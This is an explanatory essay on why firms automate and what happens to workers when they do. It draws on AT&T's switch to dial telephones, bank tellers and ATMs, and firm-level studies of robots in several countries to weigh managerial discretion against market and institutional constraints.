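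Numerical control was more capable than record-playback, however. A recording can only reproduce what a machinist has already done, while a program can guide the tool through complex curves that are very hard to cut by hand. The Air Force needed aircraft parts with such curves. This was a good reason to use numerical control for aircraft, but a weaker reason to use it for the simpler parts that most machine shops made. Since record-playback never received similar investment, nobody knows how good or cheap it might have become.

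Cabot Bank fits Braverman's theory only downstairs, where jobs became narrower, the lowest-paid workers earned less than the old operators, and computers monitored the keyers' speed. Upstairs, the bank used the same technology but gave clerks broader jobs, more training and higher pay. Cabot was not an isolated exception. Autor and colleagues cite Paul Osterman's finding that jobs with more responsibility and variety became more common in American firms during the 1990s.

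It is also hard to tell a desire for control from a desire for profit. Marglin's factory owners made money by supervising people, so they were following the cost rule, and their costs depended on how much power they had over their workers. To show that managers value control for its own sake, we would need cases where they gave up profit to get it. Noble offers one from a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, where the company let machinists run numerically controlled tools with little supervision and then ended the experiment. He believes the experiment was working and that managers feared losing their authority, but the example depends on his reading of their motives.

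### How long is the long run?

The main objection to all these arguments is that competition eventually eliminates costly choices, such as keeping unneeded clerks or buying an inferior machine because it weakens the machinists. The economist Paul Samuelson made the related point that if bosses contribute nothing, workers should be able to set up on their own and keep the profit.

Autor and colleagues note that many economists expect the most efficient combination of technology and organization to win in the long run, if there is a single best one. They add that the longer this takes, the less the final outcome matters compared with the variety of combinations in use before then.

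Cabot took a long time to reorganize its upstairs department, which turned out to be able to do its work with 18% fewer people and no new equipment. Long-serving employees said that the work had hardly changed for decades. When Autor and colleagues asked why the bank had not reorganized in the late 1980s, managers said that they had been busy absorbing the banks it had bought. The bank had overlooked a large saving even though it was under pressure to cut costs and deregulation had made its industry more competitive.

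The British textile industry also changed slowly. About 250,000 people were still weaving cotton at home well into the nineteenth century, and the putting-out system lasted until around 1850. According to Berg, independent clothmakers in the Yorkshire wool industry survived until the last quarter of the century. But competition pushed the cotton weavers' pay down to what Marglin calls an "abysmally low level", and many kept their work by accepting less and less for it.

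Large differences between competing firms are still common. The economist Chad Syverson found that, within a narrowly defined American industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022), in slides for *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, cite this gap as a reason to study managers, and give Walmart and Kmart as an example of similar companies with very different results.

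Management seems to explain part of the productivity gap between firms. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it set targets and dealt with poor performance. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak. This suggests that competition drives out badly run firms, but slowly, and faster in some markets than in others.

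These studies measure how well firms are run, not whether they automate or whom they dismiss. A firm's costs may be high because its managers are generous to their staff or because they don't know how to lower them. The size of the savings from reorganization surprised Cabot's managers, so they had not been keeping those 120 positions out of kindness. Still, the productivity gaps show that many firms can survive for some time with costs well above those of their best competitors, and some could presumably also survive a decision to automate more slowly.

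Even a short period of freedom can matter greatly to incumbent workers. With 30% of its clerks leaving each year, Cabot could have gone from 650 to 470 in about a year without dismissing anyone. A firm in which 5% leave each year would need more than six years to shrink by the same proportion. Competition is therefore more likely to prevent firms from relying on attrition where people rarely quit, and those jobs often pay the largest rents.

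### Does it matter who the manager is?

If competition left managers no discretion, replacing one competent chief executive with another would make little difference to the staff. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) test this on about 1,300 firms on the US stock market and nearly 2,400 in Denmark that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time. They compare these with firms that never had a business graduate in charge, taking account of industry, region and size.

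Before the appointment, pay in the two groups followed similar trends. Five years after it, earnings per worker had fallen behind the comparison group by about 6% in the American firms and about 3% in the Danish ones. The firms gave smaller raises but rarely cut pay outright. Labor's share of the value the firms produced fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark.

Acemoglu and colleagues find no increase in sales, investment, employment or productivity under the new executives in either country. Profits rose by about 1.5% of the firms' assets a year because labor cost less.

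A board might hire a business graduate as chief executive because it already plans to hold down pay. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look at cases in which the previous chief executive retired or died, and find similar effects. Pay at these firms had not been growing more slowly before the old executive retired, but it grew more slowly afterward if a business graduate took over. Replacing one non-business executive with another had no such effect. The researchers also use the fact that boards with more business graduates among their outside directors are more likely to choose one as chief executive. The American estimate for labor's share is the weakest of the main results, because an earlier downward trend might explain it.

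A separate test uses exports from Danish firms. When foreign demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside its control, executives without business degrees shared some of the gain with their workers, and wages rose by 1.7% for every 10% increase in value added per worker. Wages did not rise at firms run by business graduates, although their sales and investment responded in much the same way. When demand fell, neither group cut pay. Managers facing similar markets therefore made different decisions about sharing the gains, even though both groups of firms could afford to raise wages.

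It is less clear why the managers differed. Business schools may teach people to put shareholders first, or they may attract people who already do. In a 2022 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree to argue that business education itself has an effect. Either explanation would support the view that managers have discretion.

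The paper is about pay, however, and contains little evidence on automation. In Denmark, where Acemoglu and colleagues could measure robot purchases, they found that appointing a business graduate made no difference to those purchases or to outsourcing. Most firms never buy an industrial robot, so a modest effect would be hard to detect, and the paper does not measure the adoption of office software. But it contains no evidence that managers who are tougher on pay are also quicker to automate.

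Total employment did not fall, although more workers left. In the United States, the share of workers leaving rose by 4.4 percentage points after a business graduate took over. The better paid left at the highest rates, and firms replaced some of those who left with similar people. Those who left also earned less afterward than people who had left under the previous kind of manager. A new chief executive can therefore considerably affect incumbent workers without reducing total employment.

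Tougher pay policies could slow automation. If a worker costs $30 per unit of output and a machine costs $29, the firm saves money by buying the machine. If a new chief executive keeps pay 6% lower, the worker costs $28.20 and buying the machine no longer saves money. But a manager who sees workers mainly as a cost might also search harder for ways to replace them, and the two effects could cancel out. The Danish robot figures are consistent with the effects canceling out, and also with neither effect being large.

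## Why do some jobs outlast the machines that can do them?

A job can survive for decades after the invention of a machine that can do it, even if no manager tries to protect the job. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, gave up its last manual switchboard in 1978, 89 years after the invention of a machine that could connect calls. Banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines while the number of tellers rose slightly, and teller jobs began to disappear quickly only in the last decade. Most of these delays came from how firms had organized their work, the size of their markets, customers' habits and regulators' rules. Managers could change few of these on their own, even though none is a technical limit.

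### Why AT&T waited

In the early telephone system, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard, a task known as call switching. In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine that could do it, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. Later versions let callers choose a number by turning a dial.

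AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and finished converting to dial on Santa Catalina Island, off California, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose the company partly because the usual explanations for slow adoption do not fit it. AT&T was the country's largest employer, had access to capital and made its own equipment. Its engineers had been testing automatic switching since the early 1900s.

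The first part of the delay was largely technical. AT&T's early trials neither saved much money nor improved service, and the machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. For roughly 28 of the 89 years, the machine could not do the task to AT&T's standard. A handful of less demanding independent telephone companies installed Strowger's system well before AT&T did, especially in rural exchanges where it was hard to provide an operator around the clock. In 1904 AT&T's engineers visited Strowger installations in Chicago, Dayton and three other cities.

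The second obstacle was that operators were involved in almost everything else the company did. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, and helped callers who did not know a number or had trouble getting through. Even telephone numbers were designed to be spoken to an operator. In a large city, a number was the name of an exchange followed by four digits, which a caller could say but not dial. AT&T eventually solved this by printing letters on the dial, so that callers could dial the first letters of the name.

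The telephone company also had to replace handsets and directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, find other people to handle billing and emergency calls, and get regulators to approve new prices. It used newspapers, radio and announcements before films to teach the public to dial. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, although the "cutover" from the switchboard to the machine took minutes.

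Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm in this position might not automate one task at a time. Suppose the firm has ten activities, such as billing, and each combines a task of its own with call switching. An activity costs $100, minus $10 for each of its two tasks that a machine does, and minus another $15 if both tasks use the same method and therefore fit together well:

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
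|---|---|
| Nothing | $85 |
| Call switching only | $90 |
| Call switching and the activity's own task | $65 |

Automating only the switching saves $10 but loses the $15, so the firm is better off with no machines. A fully automated system is much cheaper to run, but it requires eleven investments instead of one. The firm may therefore wait a long time and then automate everything at once.

The evidence that these connections held AT&T back comes mainly from company records and histories, which do not show how many years of delay they caused. Census data show that after a cutover, the local telephone industry employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers and far fewer operators, and its total employment fell by about 30%. This is good evidence that automation required reorganization, but weaker evidence that reorganization caused the delay.

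In other organizations too, new technology has required changes to the work around it. When the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it needed a new system for identifying taxpayers and had to move work from local branches to central offices. Shops could not get the full benefit of barcode scanners until their suppliers changed the packaging. Software that looks for fraudulent payments is easier to adopt because it fits into an existing process.

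### Large cities first

By 1917 AT&T's engineers thought the machines were good enough for large cities, but the company took another 61 years to install them everywhere. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of this delay to the size of local markets. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Santa Catalina would have had about two million if each of its 2,000 or so residents had owned a telephone.

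As a city's network grew, operators had to learn more exchange names and pass calls through more colleagues, so each new subscriber cost more to serve than the last. Machines slowed this growth in costs. In a small town there was much less to save. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that costs rise in proportion to the number of possible connections, which means that doubling the number of subscribers quadruples the savings. This probably exaggerates the effect, because operators only connected the calls that people actually made. But the order in which cities adopted dial service fits the general idea:

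| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

AT&T also worried about running out of operators. It hired young women who met strict criteria, and up to 40% of them left each year. In 1930 the company expected to soon need most of the eligible young women in American cities. But cities where more young women already had jobs did not get dial service earlier, so the shortage seems to have come from AT&T's own growth rather than from competition with other employers.

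A desire to weaken unions does not explain much either. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), finds that cities whose operators had unionized by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940. But population explained nearly ten times as much of the variation, and company-run unions had already replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s.

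Regulation gave AT&T reasons both to delay automation and to pursue it. State commissions had to approve new prices, and job losses led to critical newspaper articles and eventually to hearings in Congress. But regulators also set AT&T's prices according to the capital it had invested, so buying machines gave it a reason to ask for higher rates. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia took about as long to convert, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. American regulation and AT&T's managers are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the slow pace. We can't tell from this comparison whether competition would have sped up the change, because none of the three services faced much of it.

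Local managers had some choice about timing. AT&T's headquarters made recommendations, but its regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, got it in March 1939. Some of this gap may be due to the Great Depression, when AT&T cut its investment. Still, operators' jobs in Lowell lasted 14 years longer, even though the same technology was available. Operators left quickly, so most of the women who benefited from the delay were probably hired after 1924.

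### What happened to the operators

In the companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross used newspaper reports and company records to date each city's cutover. They concentrated on about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940. After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. (The figures for young women cover white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mainly recruited.)

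For a long time, these losses did not show up in national totals. Telephone companies employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. The number of operators fell only in the next decade, to 153,000, as the share of telephones with dials reached 60%. Before then, growth in telephone use created jobs in some cities faster than machines removed them in others.

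High turnover should have made it easy to avoid dismissals. If 40% of operators leave each year, an exchange that stops hiring permanent staff two to three years before a cutover will lose 64% to 78% of its existing operators by the time it happens. Telephone companies did use temporary operators in the final months. But we can learn little about the women who meant to stay from an average turnover rate.

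To find out what happened to those women, Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers traced them through family trees on a genealogy website. They compared these operators with similar working women in the same neighborhoods, and then compared the results for cities with and without a cutover.

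Ten years later, operators from cities with a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators in the telephone industry, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job at all. Among all those still working, the typical pay of their new occupations was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. A 1933 government report covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, many of them after a period of unemployment and for lower pay.

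Women who reached working age after a cutover did better, and were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts. More of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers, although the youngest tended to work in restaurants, which paid less. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

The finding that overall employment did not fall is uncertain. The lost jobs amounted to only about 0.7% of all young women in these cities, and the employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, so a fall as large as the original loss could have gone undetected. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes this less likely. But employment did fall after cutovers in the cities hit hardest early in the Depression, so the recovery seems to have depended on other employers wanting to hire.

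### Cash machines and bank branches

Chemical Bank installed the first automated teller machine (ATM) in the United States in 1969, according to the blog Conversable Economist. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to the blog Econlife. Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, argues that such technology moves workers into new jobs more than it replaces them.

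His explanation is that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. According to his figures, quoted by the investment firm Finch Capital, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time solving customers' financial problems.

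These figures do not quite show that ATMs saved tellers' jobs. A city with 100 branches would have gone from 2,000 tellers to 1,859, a 7% drop. To keep all 2,000, it would have needed 54% more branches. The national total may still have risen, since it covers different years and includes rural areas.

The ATM was also not the only reason for the new branches. As Conversable Economist points out, many states relaxed their limits on branches during the 1980s and 1990s, so banks would probably have opened some of them anyway. Bessen's figures cannot separate the two causes, but they do show how much depends on the answer. For a city that started with 100 branches:

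| Share of branch growth caused by ATMs | Tellers in 2004 without ATMs | Tellers in 2004 with ATMs | Effect of ATMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 1,859 | −7% |
| Half | 2,430 | 1,859 | −23% |
| None | 2,860 | 1,859 | −35% |

On these assumptions, ATMs reduced the number of urban tellers in every case, and deregulation may have hidden much of the loss. But the table assumes that ATMs caused the entire fall from 20 tellers to 13. If banks responded to the new rules by opening smaller branches, ATMs caused less of the fall.

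Competition does not seem to have forced banks to buy ATMs. *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) found that larger banks, and those in local markets dominated by a few banks, were more likely to adopt them. Regulation also influenced the decision. *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* found that banks with more branches adopted ATMs sooner, which suggests that an ATM card was worth more to customers who could use it in many places. *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) found signs that banks used ATMs to win customers from their rivals, not only to replace tellers.

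Managers had more influence over what tellers did once the machines had arrived. For *It's Not Just the ATMs* (2001), Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues conducted interviews at two American banks between 1997 and 1999. The banks restructured their lower-skilled jobs differently, with different effects on tellers. Hunter and colleagues conclude that technology makes reforming work possible, but that its effects on jobs and pay depend on managers' strategies. Like the study of Cabot Bank, this shows that managers could choose how to design jobs, but not that they could have kept the same number of tellers.

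### When customers stop coming

The number of full-time bank tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a government survey series. Including part-timers, there were 502,700 teller jobs in 2016, according to a copy of an official job guide on the website CareerPlanner. By 2025 there were 339,200, almost a third fewer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

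ATMs took over some of tellers' tasks but left customers with reasons to visit a branch. Online and mobile banking removed many of those reasons. People could deposit checks with their phones, so banks no longer needed as many branches. Further automation of tellers' work therefore affected the number of branches very differently than ATMs had.

Banks were slow to close branches at first. In *The Branch Puzzle*, Anenberg, Chang and colleagues (2018) noted that the number of branches had fallen only slightly since 2013, although many other businesses whose products had moved online had closed far more of their premises. The decline then sped up. The United States had more than 90,000 branches at its peak and has lost about 20,000 since 2010, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*. Banks closed more than 4,000 in 2020, as the pandemic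 pushed customers online. Teller jobs have fallen by a larger proportion than branches, and in less time, so the remaining branches probably employ fewer tellers each.

*The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) examines branch openings and closures from 2001 to 2023 and finds that a branch's survival depends largely on how profitable its deposits are, and hardly at all on its lending. Suppose a branch holds $50 million in deposits and the bank earns 4% a year on them. If customers accept 1% interest, the branch brings in $1.5 million a year before running costs. If they will move their money unless they get 3.5%, it brings in only $250,000. The tellers cost the same in both cases, and the customers have access to the same banking apps.

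In recent years, banks have closed about 5% of their branches a year in the areas where customers respond most to interest rates, and less than 2% in areas where they respond less. These rate-sensitive customers also tend to be younger, better educated and quicker to use mobile banking, so it is hard to tell how many branches closed because deposits had become less profitable and how many because fewer people visited. Under either explanation, the remaining tellers kept their jobs partly because some customers had not changed their habits.

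Bank tellers in the United States may follow those in Scandinavia, where some countries have closed up to 90% of their branches. Narayanan and colleagues expect the number of American branches to keep falling. American banks have had access to much the same technology, so most of their remaining branches are open for reasons other than technical limits.

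## What happens to workers at firms that automate?

Firms that buy robots or other automated machinery usually grow faster than firms that don't, and often add staff. But their rivals tend to lose jobs, and their own long-serving workers become more likely to leave. Economists learned this by following thousands of firms, rather than one bank or one telephone company. They still disagree about whether the machines themselves add or remove jobs. Much of the difference between firms seems to come from their customers, size and staff, which leaves less for managers' preferences to explain.

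### How to tell what the machines did

In several countries, researchers can link a firm's accounts to records of everyone on its payroll. They look for signs of an "automation event", such as a customs record of an imported robot or a sudden rise in spending on automation, and compare what happens afterward with what happens at similar firms that had no such event.

Comparing employment at firms that automate with employment at firms that don't can easily mislead. Suppose a furniture maker with 100 workers wins an order that would normally require 130. It buys robots and manages with 115, while a rival with no new orders stays at 100. Comparing the two firms suggests that the robots added 15 jobs, but without them the furniture maker would have employed 15 more people.

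Now suppose the firm has no new order but uses robots to cut its prices and take customers from the rival. It grows from 100 workers to 110, while the rival shrinks from 100 to 85. The firm with robots now employs 25 more people than the rival, but the two firms together employ five fewer than before.

### Three studies of French factories

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots in that time, but they were mostly large and employed 20% of manufacturing workers. Hours worked at these firms rose by 10.9% relative to similar firms in the same industry and area. Labor's share of the value the robot buyers produced fell by 4.3 percentage points, as we would expect if machines had taken over some tasks.

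To look for losses elsewhere, the economists measured how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of firms that bought robots. The overlap can differ even between two furniture makers if one also sells metal goods, a market where robots are common. A firm's employment fell by 2.5% for every 10 percentage points of robot adoption by its competitors.

In these estimates, which give larger firms more weight, the gain at the adopting firms shrinks to 3.5%, and the margin of error includes zero. For every 1,000 jobs in an average industry, the adopters' own growth added 7 jobs and competition from them removed 39, a net loss of 32.

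These figures may not measure the effect of robots alone. A firm with a popular new product would take business from its rivals with or without robots. The study compares 2010 with 2015, so it cannot show whether the adopters were already growing when they bought the machines. It also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) tracks firms before and after they first imported robots. In its customs records for 1994 to 2013, 859 of 57,110 manufacturers imported robots. In a simple comparison, firms that had imported robots again employed about 11% more people. But these firms had been growing faster than others for five years before they imported their first robot, and their employment lead gradually faded afterward. This suggests that strong demand had led them both to hire and to buy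 robots.

To isolate the effect of robots, Bonfiglioli and colleagues scored each firm on two things that later orders could not have changed. One was the share of its staff in 1994 who did work that robots can do, such as welding, painting and assembling. The other was how much the rest of its industry already relied on robots. A firm is exposed to robots only if both are high, since a robot that can weld does not threaten welders' jobs in an industry where robots are impractical.

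More exposed firms were more likely to go on to import robots, and they lost jobs relative to less exposed firms. Moving from an industry poorly suited to robots to a well-suited one would slow annual employment growth by 0.36 percentage points more at a firm where 52% of the staff were replaceable than at one where 20% were. That adds up to a difference in employment of about 7% over 19 years.

A weakness of this result is that it is just as strong among firms that never imported a robot. Some of these firms may have bought robots from suppliers in France, and the customs records would miss those purchases. But the exposure score may also reflect other problems at factories with many welders and assemblers, such as losing business to rivals with robots.

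Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, reach the opposite conclusion with French data from 1995 to 2017. They measure automation mainly by the value of all a firm's industrial machinery and tools, excluding vehicles and office equipment. Employment rises after firms invest in these machines, even among unskilled industrial workers. The firms that invested had not been growing unusually fast beforehand.

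A firm might still invest just when a large order arrives, so Aghion and colleagues also look for investments with a cause outside the firm. Suppose a French factory buys its machines from a group of German suppliers. If those suppliers start winning customers in the rest of Europe, their machines have probably become better or cheaper. The factory then has a reason to invest that is unrelated to its own orders. Among firms in this position, a 10% increase in machinery raised employment by about 4%.

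Rivals within France lost jobs in this study too. But across whole industries, a 10% increase in machinery raised employment by about 10%, though with a wide margin of error. The gain was clear only in industries that face strong competition from imports. Aghion and colleagues infer that French firms in these industries took business mainly from foreign competitors, so some of the jobs gained in France presumably replaced jobs abroad. They warn that a country that discourages automation to protect jobs may lose them to foreign firms.

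The studies disagree partly because they count different machines as automation. Robots make up less than 0.3% of spending on equipment, according to research that Aghion and colleagues cite. A factory that replaces an old lathe with a better one may lower its costs, sell more and hire more people, without taking a task away from anyone. A welding robot is more likely to displace a welder.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues tested this explanation by adding other machinery for lifting, loading and welding to their measure. The estimated job loss fell by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero. This brought their result closer to that of Aghion and colleagues, though the estimate did not become positive. By 2023, Aghion and colleagues had also changed how they described the machines and retitled their paper *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*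 (2023). A companion paper, *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), finds that employment and wages rose in parts of France that invested more.

The French evidence for job losses at rival firms is stronger than the evidence for job losses at the firms that install robots. Two of the studies find losses at rivals, and they cover different machines and use different methods. A worker can therefore lose a job to a robot that their own employer never bought. The manager who cut the job then works for a different firm from the manager who chose the robot, and may have had little choice.

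### Who leaves, and how

A firm's total employment can grow while some of its workers lose their jobs. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) followed individual workers by linking Dutch records of pay and benefits to a survey of 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. The survey asked how much each firm spent on outside automation services, which covered technologies such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service.

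Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts. Bessen and colleagues looked for years in which automation's share of a firm's costs was at least three times its usual level, and 29% of the firms had at least one such year. Employment at these firms grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than at other firms, although it slowed or even fell around the years of high spending.

The economists compared workers at firms that automated with similar workers at firms that automated several years later. For example, they compared workers at a firm that automated in 2003 with workers at firms that did not automate until 2008 or later. They did not use firms that never automated as the comparison, because firms that automate were growing faster anyway.

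The study focused on workers who had been at the firm for at least three years. In the fifth year, counting the year of automation as the first, 12.5% of those still at an automating firm left, compared with 8.8% at firms that had not yet automated. So about 70% of the departures from automating firms that year would probably have happened without automation.

The average incumbent worker lost 1% of a year's earnings in the first year and 3% in the fifth. The five-year total was about 10% of a year's earnings, or €4,000. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) put the total at 9% in the published version. People who had work earned about as much per day as they would have if their firm had not automated. The loss came from time without a job, which averaged 13 extra days per worker over the five years. Benefits replaced only 15% of the lost earnings.

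These averages include everyone who stayed at the firm and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, each lost about a year's pay. In the 2020 draft, losses were somewhat larger for older workers, people at small firms and those with low pay for their age. Early retirement was 18% more common in the fifth year than it would otherwise have been. Spending on computers led to no such losses.

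Workers with less than three years at the firm did not lose income on average. They may have found it easier to adapt, or the firm may have hired them with the new technology in mind. The study does not follow people the firm would have hired if it had not automated, so it would miss most of the harm from a hiring freeze.

The extra departures include dismissals, resignations and retirements, which the study cannot separate. Unemployment benefits account for all of the additional benefit income, so some people probably did not leave by choice. But the departures built up over several years, not in a single year as in a mass layoff. Another version of the paper, *Automatic Reaction* (2023), concludes that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do.

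Bessen and colleagues offer several reasons for the slow pace of departures. Most of these workers had permanent contracts, which made them expensive to dismiss. A new system can also take years to install after the firm starts paying for it, and workers and managers need time to find out who fits the remaining work. Managers therefore did not entirely control even the timing of the departures, which also depended on contract rules, an institutional constraint, and installation, a technical one.

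The Dutch estimates may understate the harm. If the firms that automated took business from those that had not yet automated, workers in the comparison group also suffered, which would make the difference between the groups too small.

### Fewer managers, more of other staff

Dixon's *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (2020) reports that Canadian firms that invested in robots employed more people in total but had fewer managers, each of whom supervised more workers. The paper is a Statistics Canada version of joint work with Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu, which a journal published as *The Robot Revolution* (2021).

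For example, a factory might go from 100 production workers and 10 supervisors to 110 production workers and 8 supervisors. It has added eight jobs overall, but a fifth of the supervisors' jobs are gone, and each remaining supervisor manages almost 14 people instead of 10.

Dixon's explanation is that much of a manager's work is checking other people's work, and robots leave less to check. A robot welds the same way every time, does not get tired, and cannot slow down to manipulate a production quota. The number of middle-skilled workers, such as technicians and machinists, also fell as firms invested in robots, while the numbers of low-skilled and high-skilled workers rose.

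Amazon's warehouses illustrate how robots can create low-skilled work. Workers used to walk from shelf to shelf to find products. After Amazon redesigned the work, robots brought the products to workers, who picked and packed them. The robots could not pick and pack well, so bringing products to workers faster created more of that work for people.

Robots also changed who made decisions. In an earlier draft of the Canadian study, decisions about training moved from managers to other employees, while decisions about production technology moved up to owners and corporate headquarters. The theory that bosses automate to gain control over workers therefore needs to treat owners and managers separately, because in these firms owners gained authority over technology and managers lost some.

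The evidence on managers comes from a survey of 3,981 businesses between 2001 and 2006, so it describes an older generation of robots. It is also a correlation, and a company that was already removing layers of management might have bought robots as part of the same plan.

The survey also asked firms about their strategic priorities. Firms that invested in robots placed more importance than other firms on improving product and service quality, but no more on reducing labor costs. Dixon concludes that cutting labor costs was not the motive. But a firm that buys a robot for its precision may still employ fewer machinists as a result, and managers may prefer to say in a government survey that they care about quality.

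Evidence from Finland also suggests that many firms have aims other than replacing workers. *Automation, Work and Productivity* (Heyman, Norbäck and Persson, 2021) cites a study of a Finnish program that subsidized investment in technology, which firms used to make new products rather than to replace workers. These firms may not be typical, however, because a government is probably more willing to subsidize new products than layoffs.

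The economists Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found in surveys of Spanish manufacturers that larger, more productive firms were more likely to adopt robots. Scale is a plausible reason. If a robot costs €200,000 to install and saves €1 per part, a factory that makes 100,000 parts a year recovers the cost in two years, while one that makes 10,000 takes 20 years. The Spanish firms that adopted robots gained jobs relative to those that did not, and the adopters' competitors lost jobs, as in France.

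### How much of the difference is discretion?

If two firms buy the same machines and only one of them cuts staff, their managers may have made different choices. But they may also have different customers. Bonfiglioli and colleagues set out a model in which a firm's employment is proportional to

(1 − κ) × (w/r)^(κ(σ − 1))

Here κ is the share of tasks that machines do, w/r is the cost of a worker relative to that of a machine, and σ is the percentage by which sales rise when the firm cuts its price by 1%. The first part of the formula represents the tasks workers lose, and the second represents the growth from lower costs.

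Suppose that a worker costs 1.5 times as much as a machine, and that a firm with no machines would employ 100 people:

| Share of tasks automated | Workers if σ = 3 | Workers if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94 | 111 |
| 50% | 75 | 113 |
| 80% | 38 | 73 |

If both firms automate half of their tasks, one loses a quarter of its jobs and the other increases its jobs by an eighth. Both managers are maximizing profit, and the results differ only because the second firm's customers are more sensitive to price. The French data weakly support this idea. Exposure to robots seems to have eliminated fewer jobs in industries where customers switch more readily between products, although the difference is not quite statistically significant.

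Firm size may matter even more. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, studied 14,720 Portuguese firms that imported automation technology between 2004 and 2021. Portugal makes almost none of this equipment, so import records capture most purchases. Like Bessen and colleagues, Tiedtke compared firms that had automated with firms that automated later.

Across all these firms, automation raised hours worked by about 9%. Five years after the event, hours had risen by about 19% at firms with fewer than 50 employees and fallen by about 29% at larger ones. (These are logarithmic changes, so the actual fall is closer to 25%.) Most of the firms were small, but the large ones employed most of the workers. Weighted by firm size, the average effect is a 17% fall in hours. Tiedtke cites a 2025 study of Italian firms with similar results.

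Tiedtke suggests that this explains why studies disagree, since those that give more weight to large firms are more likely to find job losses. But weighting does not explain the disagreement in France. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave large firms more weight, the job gain at adopting firms shrank but did not become a loss. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found job losses with or without weighting.

Also unexpectedly, hours in Portugal rose most for people with little education and for blue-collar workers, mainly at small firms. At large firms, scientists, engineers and other technical professionals lost the most. In Canada, robot adoption was associated with more high-skilled workers. The technologies differ, though, since computers and other data-processing machines made up 40% to 50% of the Portuguese imports and robots were a tiny share.

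Heyman and colleagues offer a theory of why successful firms might cut more jobs. They distinguish "leading" firms, which have valuable assets such as patents and know-how, from "laggard" firms, which have few. In their theory, a leading firm automates more because it produces more and so gains more from lowering the cost of each unit. It then displaces more production workers than its growth creates jobs for. Growth outweighs displacement at laggard firms because they automate less.

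Swedish data from 1996 to 2015 fit this theory, but the evidence is indirect because Heyman and colleagues had no data on which machines the firms bought. They looked at how each firm's mix of occupations changed as its productivity rose. At firms where fewer than about 40% to 60% of the staff had a university-level education, higher productivity came with more people in occupations that machines could take over, while at firms with more educated staff, it came with fewer. The pattern almost disappeared in highly competitive industries.

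Managers deciding whether to automate face circumstances such as their firm's size, customers and staff, even if earlier managers helped to create them. Differences in employment that result from these circumstances are not evidence of managerial discretion. Differences that remain after accounting for them may not reflect discretion either, because researchers cannot see everything that matters to a firm, such as a contract it is about to lose.

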